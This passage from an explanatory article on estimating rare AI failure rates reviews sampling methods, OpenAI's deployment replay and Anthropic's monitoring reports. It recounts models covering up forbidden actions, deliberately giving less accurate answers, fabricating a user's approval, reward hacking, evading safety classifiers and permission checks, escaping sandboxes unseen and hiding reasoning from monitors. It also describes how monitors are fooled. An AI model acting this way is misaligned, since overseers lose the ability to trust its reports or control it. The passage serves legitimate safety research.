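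Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling worked best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark and found the comparison less clear. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token, so it estimated a rate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they had adjusted the estimates using the true rates, which a developer wouldn't have. The method that recombines activations avoided zeros but overestimated the rate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

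Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that moves toward the target token in stages, working with activations instead of text. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. Which method came out ahead depended on the cost of each kind of error. Under Wu and Hilton's rule, the penalty is

(true rate / estimate) − log(true rate / estimate) − 1

Under this scoring rule, an estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high receives a penalty of 1.4. The recombination method did better under this rule because it tended to overestimate. Under rules that treated both errors about equally, the new method did better or nearly as well. A developer deciding whether to release a model for high-stakes use would probably prefer to overestimate.

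Even the reference rates are unreliable at the bottom of the range. A token with a rate of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so chance could easily put its measured rate off by half. A four-layer model producing a single token is also very different from an agent producing a harmful plan.

### Rare answers to a single query

A harmful answer can be rare even when the query never changes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They first generated one answer per request from each model by choosing the most likely token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request.

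| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one predictable answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and the right-hand column is sensitive to its mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests with no harmful answers would still get at least one flag. The true figures for the two safest models rule out an error rate that high on their answers, but a lower rate could still inflate the counts.

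To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues built a less safe version of each model. They compared the model's average internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of the difference as the model wrote. They also blended this version with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens, to keep the answers close to what the original might write. They then corrected the result with importance sampling, weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

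The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would contain 0.05 harmful answers on average. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. It can also miss part of the risk if the original model has ways of being harmful that the altered one rarely shows.

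Small changes in wording made a very large difference to the estimates. Another model reworded each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 0.15% with the riskiest rewording, about 300 million times higher. The lower estimate is far below any rate that 10,000 samples could confirm, so the exact ratio means little. But plain sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers at about the predicted rates. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about a question that users will phrase in thousands of ways.

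Angell and colleagues also combined their estimates with extreme value theory. They used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. Unlike the method of Jones and colleagues, theirs doesn't need a fixed target sentence. However, a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method works on new kinds of requests.

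Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also used a less safe model, in their case a version of Qwen 3 4B with its tendency to refuse removed. At each step of an answer they mixed the two models' logits:

mixed logits = α × (original) + (1 − α) × (less safe version)

They measured how often the mixture complied with a harmful request at several values of α. Below 50%, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, so they extended the line to α = 1, the original model. For example, if the mixture complied 10% of the time at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line would give about 0.03% for the original.

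Pernice and Aranguri took requests that had produced no compliance in 100 answers and tried to tell which would produce any in 100,000. Their method sorted the requests better than importance sampling did, and as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. That saving applies to sorting requests, not to the accuracy of the estimated rate. Pernice and Aranguri caution that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

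Savings of this size are useful but small compared with the gap between training and deployment sample counts. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, a 30-fold saving would still leave about 33 million answers to sample for a single query.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Staged simulation could save much more, because its cost grows with the number of zeros in the rate instead of with the rarity itself. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones:

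P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 given stage 1) × … × P(failure given the last stage)

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build RARETRAP, a method that needs only a model's answers. They tested it on ten models with public weights and two closed ones, estimating how often a prompt leads to an extremely long or repetitive answer. RARETRAP starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most extreme answers. The least extreme of those answers sets a cutoff. RARETRAP then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts, accepting only changes that keep the answer at or above the cutoff, until it has 1,000 prompts again. Each round multiplies the estimated probability of reaching the cutoff by one tenth.

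One run estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would generate at least 20,000 tokens. A tenth of the random prompts led to at least 878 tokens. The cutoff for the top tenth rose to 1,719 tokens in the second round and 8,118 in the third. In the last set, 33.5% of prompts led to at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000.

That run used 3,700 queries, in which plain sampling would have found 1.2 such answers on average, so the benefit at this rate is modest. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, nine stages would take about 8,200 queries, while plain sampling would need a billion to find one case. Nobody has shown that the method remains accurate at such low rates. Eshra and colleagues compared it with plain sampling in four configurations, and the averages agreed. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates in those comparisons.

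The method also needs a graded measure of severity. An 8,000-token answer is a natural step toward a 20,000-token one, but the steps toward blackmail are less obvious. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains an exact trigger, such as the hash with leading zeros that Ziegler and colleagues imagined, there may be no intermediate behavior to select for.

Finally, the prompts are nothing like normal use. The method uses a language model, either the tested one or a smaller one, to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens. The choice of that model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. In the Claude runs, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial random prompts and about 30% by the fourth set. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but are not estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment.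 Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, gives more realistic prompts, but it still relies on counting, so it has the same trouble with very rare events.

### Estimating a rate from the model's structure

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate failure rates without finding a single failure. It gives the example of a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all unusually strong at once. If each feature is strong in one case out of 100, and the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

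(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

No amount of sampling could measure this, but a researcher could estimate each feature's rate from a few thousand ordinary inputs.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the features are independent. Suppose one input in a million comes from a context in which each feature is strong 90% of the time. This would barely change how often each feature is strong overall, but all 20 would be strong together in 12% of those inputs. That gives a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, or about 120,000 catastrophes in a trillion samples. A structural estimate therefore has to capture how features depend on each other in rare contexts, and ordinary inputs provide little information about that.

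One of the center's proposals is to follow a whole distribution of inputs through the network. The simplest version calculates the mean and covariance of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. This treats the activations in every layer as normally distributed, which they generally aren't, and the errors could be especially large in the tails. When the center published these ideas, its methods had not outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

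A rough estimate might be enough to distinguish a well-meaning model from one that is only pretending to be safe. The center argues that a well-meaning model would almost never carry out a complex catastrophic action by accident. A model that was pretending would sometimes misjudge whether it was being tested, so it would take such actions at a much higher rate, even if that rate was still too low for a red team to notice.

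In 2025 the center narrowed its goal to outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output, as Eric Neyman describes in *ARC progress update*. This goal is based on the "matching sampling principle", the idea that a method that uses a network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Hilton, describes the principle as a conjecture.

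*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies untrained multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. For wide networks, a calculation that used no samples was substantially more efficient than random sampling, and the paper also demonstrates the method on low-probability events. Such calculations are much harder for a trained language model, because training creates the kind of dependence between features that makes the 20-feature calculation unreliable.

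If the approach worked on language models, a structural estimate would assign a probability even to a failure that training had never sampled. Because that probability depends on the model's parameters, training could lower it directly. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* includes a small demonstration of this kind of training, but says that doing it with frontier models is still a long way off.

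## Rates observed in deployed models

Developers can also measure failure rates in real use, by running a new model on conversations that people had with an older one before release and by monitoring the new model after release. Both methods count failures, so neither can measure a rate of one in a billion, but they show how models behave in contexts that nobody designed as a test.

### Replaying past conversations

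OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes a reply by the old model, and has the new model write a replacement. It then searches the new replies for undesirable behavior. OpenAI uses the share of replies that show a behavior to forecast that behavior's rate after release, and can later compare the forecast with the rate in real traffic.

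The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with models ranging from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of behavior, such as lying about tools and producing disallowed sexual content. It registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking in advance and made those for the earlier models retrospectively.

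The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behavior's true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. At 2.5 billion messages a day, OpenAI would expect 375,000 or 167,000 cases a day instead of 250,000. The largest errors were around a factor of ten.

The most important behaviors to forecast are those whose rates change with a new model. Among behaviors that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, Deployment Simulation forecast rates much better than two alternatives: using failure rates on deliberately difficult prompts, as OpenAI does for its system cards, and assuming that the old model's rates would continue. The advantage over difficult prompts is better evidence than the advantage over the old rates, because selecting behaviors that changed this much guarantees that the old rates are wrong by at least a factor of 1.5.

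To isolate forecast errors caused by flaws in the simulation, OpenAI simulated a model already in use and compared the result with that model's real traffic. To isolate errors caused by changes in what users ask, it compared forecasts from older conversations with forecasts from conversations with the new model. Flaws in the simulation caused much of the error, especially the largest misses. OpenAI expects these flaws to be easier to fix than errors caused by changes in user behavior.

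Models could barely distinguish replayed traffic from real traffic. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as a test, compared with almost 100% of traditional evaluations.

Agents are harder to replay because one session can involve hundreds of tool calls, and repeating them on live systems could do damage. OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools, using 120,000 sessions of its employees working with GPT-5.4 agents. When this model had access to the original session, the code repository and records of past tool calls, a classifier could hardly distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. By the rule of three, a behavior that never appeared in 120,000 sessions could still occur as often as once in 40,000 sessions.

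### What the one-in-200,000 floor means

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a million replayed messages would contain about five cases on average, but a given sample could easily contain three or eight. In a day with 2.5 billion messages, a behavior this rare would occur about 12,500 times.

The lowest failure rate that replaying conversations can reliably detect is inversely proportional to the number replayed. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a million-sample run would miss about 90% of the time. If each message were its own conversation, ChatGPT's users would encounter that failure 250 times a day. Extrapolating from the riskiest queries might help forecast lower rates, but only if the assumed trend holds.

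This floor is higher than the one-in-N threshold of a large training run. R1-Zero's 5.3 million training outputs would contain about 27 cases of a behavior that occurs once in 200,000 outputs, if training had the same mix of contexts as deployment. The main advantage of replay is therefore that its contexts come from real use, not that it can find unlikely outputs.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, a form of reward hacking called "calculator hacking". This had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study and was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in the traffic. An automated audit of simulated conversations, in which the new model answered the same users as the old one, would have revealed it before release. The audit didn't require anyone to anticipate the behavior, or the old model to have shown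 it in the original conversations.

One retrospective success is limited evidence, especially since calculator hacking was common. Replay also can't cover contexts that aren't in any log yet, such as tasks that become possible only with a new tool or a more capable model.

### Monitoring rates in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic monitors how new models behave when its own employees use them. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to a limited group of customers in April 2026, reports several very low rates. One is the rate of cover-ups, in which the model did something it appeared to know was forbidden and then tried to hide it. In one case, the model used a prohibited method to get the exact answer to an estimation problem, then reasoned that its submitted answer should not be too accurate. In another, it edited files without permission and kept the changes out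 of the version history.

Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, all involving earlier versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used internally. It found none in the final version, but how reassuring this is depends on how many of that version's transcripts were monitored. Finding none in a million transcripts would still be consistent with a rate of three in a million, which is higher than the upper limit reported for the earlier versions.

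Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 and its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 report similar monitoring. (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.) In one case, a system required the user's approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written. It also split up commands so that a malfunctioning security check would not recognize them.

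The table gives the reported limits. A completion is one output from the model, and a transcript can contain many. Claude's volume is not public, so the last column applies each limit to 2.5 billion completions or transcripts, the number of messages ChatGPT received per day in mid-2025.

| Behavior | Model | Reported rate | Maximum per million | Maximum in 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover-ups | Mythos Preview, earlier versions | below 1 in a million transcripts | 1 | 2,500 |
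| Clear dishonesty, such as planting a software flaw and reporting it as a discovery | Mythos Preview, earlier versions | below 0.0002% of completions | 2 | 5,000 |
| Putting confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open | Mythos Preview, earlier and final versions | below 0.0002% of completions | 2 | 5,000 |
| Circumventing restrictions | Mythos Preview, mostly earlier versions | below 0.01% of completions | 100 | 250,000 |
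| Circumventing safety classifiers or network restrictions | Opus 5 | below 0.01% of completions | 100 | 250,000 |
| Working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks | Fable 5.1, final and near-final versions | below 0.01% of completions | 100 | 250,000 |
| Preparing to launch agents with permission checks disabled | Fable 5.1 | below 0.001% of completions | 10 | 25,000 |

In each case, Anthropic detected the behavior with automated offline monitoring, which checks records of what the model has already done. The traffic was internal to Anthropic, and for Fable 5.1 it included both evaluation transcripts and ordinary work. The last column therefore illustrates the rates at scale but does not predict what consumers would see. Anthropic warns that cover-ups may be more common in other kinds of use.

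The rate also depends on whether it is measured per completion or per session. If an agent's session contains 100 completions and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of including a workaround, about 1% of sessions will contain one. Because the published limit for workarounds is 0.01% for all three models, the figures can't be used to tell whether the behavior is becoming rarer, since even a tenfold drop could leave the published number unchanged.

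These behaviors are also much more common in some situations than the overall rates suggest. Mythos Preview mostly tried to circumvent restrictions when it lacked access it needed, or when a bug or outage blocked its work. If one completion in 1,000 occurred in such a situation, an overall rate of one in 10,000 would mean a rate of about 10% in those situations.

### Failures that training had already sampled

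Some of the failures in these cards were common in training. Anthropic tested its models on computer tasks that began with a login screen and provided no password. Every production Claude model tried to guess the credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 resorted to more extreme workarounds in about 20% of runs. Some training environments had accidentally rewarded this behavior, so more training samples would have made the problem worse. Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use environments encouraged such hacks or made them possible, and removed those environments from future training runs.

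Mythos Preview is a less clear-cut case. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training and found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, or about 500 per million. The company saw this warning sign but didn't know how the behavior would carry over to real work.

Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours before allowing its staff to use it as an agent. The tests included replaying a week of real prompts from internal coding work. The tests missed the most concerning behaviors, which appeared only when employees used the model more widely. Internal use produced a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down every user's similar evaluations.

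Anthropic gives several reasons its testing missed these behaviors. Its automated auditor struggled to imitate very long sessions, the small test group used the model in fewer ways than the whole company did, and the worst behaviors were so rare that finding them would have taken many more transcripts. The later card for Fable 5.1 calls the last problem an inherent limitation of behavioral tests, because no feasible number of investigations could characterize the rarest behaviors well.

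### What a detected rate omits

If a monitor catches a share r of all failures and raises no false alarms, then

true rate = detected rate / r

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the monitoring of Mythos Preview in enough detail to show how much r can vary. One monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.6, read every completion with written reasoning from the most common agent tools, but only for employees the system covered. Another read both prompts and completions, but mostly on a sample of the traffic. A second stage removed about 95% of this monitor's alerts, and researchers manually reviewed around 50 cases a week.

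The current version of the second monitor flagged all the synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior in one test, and 87% of those in a harder one. Adding 200,000 tokens of harmless text before the harder transcripts reduced this to 63%. Adding another 200,000 tokens after them reduced it to 32%, although Anthropic considers that test less like its real setup. The monitor caught almost nothing when a tester from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used the best attack strategy found. With a failure like that, the detected rate would be close to zero even if the true rate were high.

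False alarms make very rare behaviors even harder to find. The second monitor flags about 1% of internal traffic, so in a million monitored items, a single cover-up would be one of about 10,000 alerts, which the second stage would reduce to about 500. In a test of that stage, Anthropic inserted five simulated attack transcripts into a day's traffic, and four reached reviewers. The 95% confidence interval for that success rate is 28% to more than 99%.

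Some traffic gets no monitoring. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes an evaluation in which Claude models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, with three incidents of hacking real websites, or about one per 47,000 runs. Anthropic noticed only when problems at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records, so the detected rate before the review was zero.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some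 are weakening faster than the institute expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over very long texts. AISI didn't measure how often they do this in ordinary use.

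In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

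If a monitor that used to catch 85% of failures now catches 55%, the detected rate falls by about a third even though the model behaves the same.

Missed failures affect OpenAI's forecasts too. The forecasts' median error of 1.5 measures how far the detected rate in simulation is from the detected rate in deployment. If the detector misses the same failures in both, the two rates can agree while both are far too low. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting some behaviors depends on readable reasoning, and that it might miss them if future models learned to hide their intent.

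### Whether deployment corrects itself

Deployment reveals failures that training missed, and developers can then train on them. On this view, comparing a fixed number of training samples (N) with a much larger number of deployment samples (M) is misleading, because N grows as the model is used.

After the early incidents with Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training environments that penalized the model for escalating its own permissions, cleaning up destructively, and going beyond its task. Some started with the misbehavior already under way, to teach the model to admit it and avoid making things worse. Anthropic deliberately did not copy the situations in which the incidents had occurred, so any improvement in those situations had to come from generalization. It reports that the final version was greatly improved, though the tendencies had not completely disappeared. Anthropic also changed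 other parts of training, so the new environments may not account for all of the improvement.

This process is enough when the stakes are low and the developer can recognize the failures. In his interview with Filan, Ziegler credits Paul Christiano with dividing alignment into the two corresponding problems of handling high stakes and judging a model's outputs correctly.

Failures accumulate before a developer can detect and fix a behavior. Suppose a developer reviews 25% of all outputs and recognizes 80% of the failures in them, so each failure has a 20% chance of detection. On average, the fifth failure will be the first one detected, however rare the behavior is. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ and 2.5 billion messages a day, that takes two days. Fixing the problem may take much longer. Anthropic needed several months to develop its remedy for blackmail, and a 90-day delay would allow another 225 failures.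 If the fix then worked completely, the total would be about 230, instead of the 1,000 expected in a trillion samples without a fix.

Detecting and fixing a failure after it happens is a good outcome for insults in recipe chats, but if the failure causes irreversible harm, even perfect detection and an instant fix would come too late to prevent the first case. Each new kind of failure would also happen at least once before it was fixed, and a new model could bring back old kinds. In OpenAI's pre-release tests, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

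Undetected failures don't enter the training data. One of Anthropic's partners found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had exploited a flaw in a test sandbox to read files outside it. Fable 5 had done the same thing, but the partner didn't discover this until it then searched its older records. The incident was minor, but it shows that a failure can go unnoticed until a later model repeats it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents after its own incidents. Anthropic also built a classifier for risky training environments, designed to avoid teaching the model to evade it.

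Anthropic argues in its risk update that a model that attacked its developer would probably do so more than once, which would give monitors several chances to detect it. If the model attacks independently and with the same probability at each of many opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack is at most about 37%, but the other 63% includes the chance of no attack. When the expected number of attacks is one, the chances are 37% for none, 37% for exactly one and 26% for more. If an attack occurs, there is a 58% chance that it is the only one. When the expected number is 0.1, that chance is 95%.

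The rarest failures usually happen only once, so fixing them afterward would prevent little. Anthropic limits its own claim to threats it can recover from. It also urged outside users of Mythos Preview not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.
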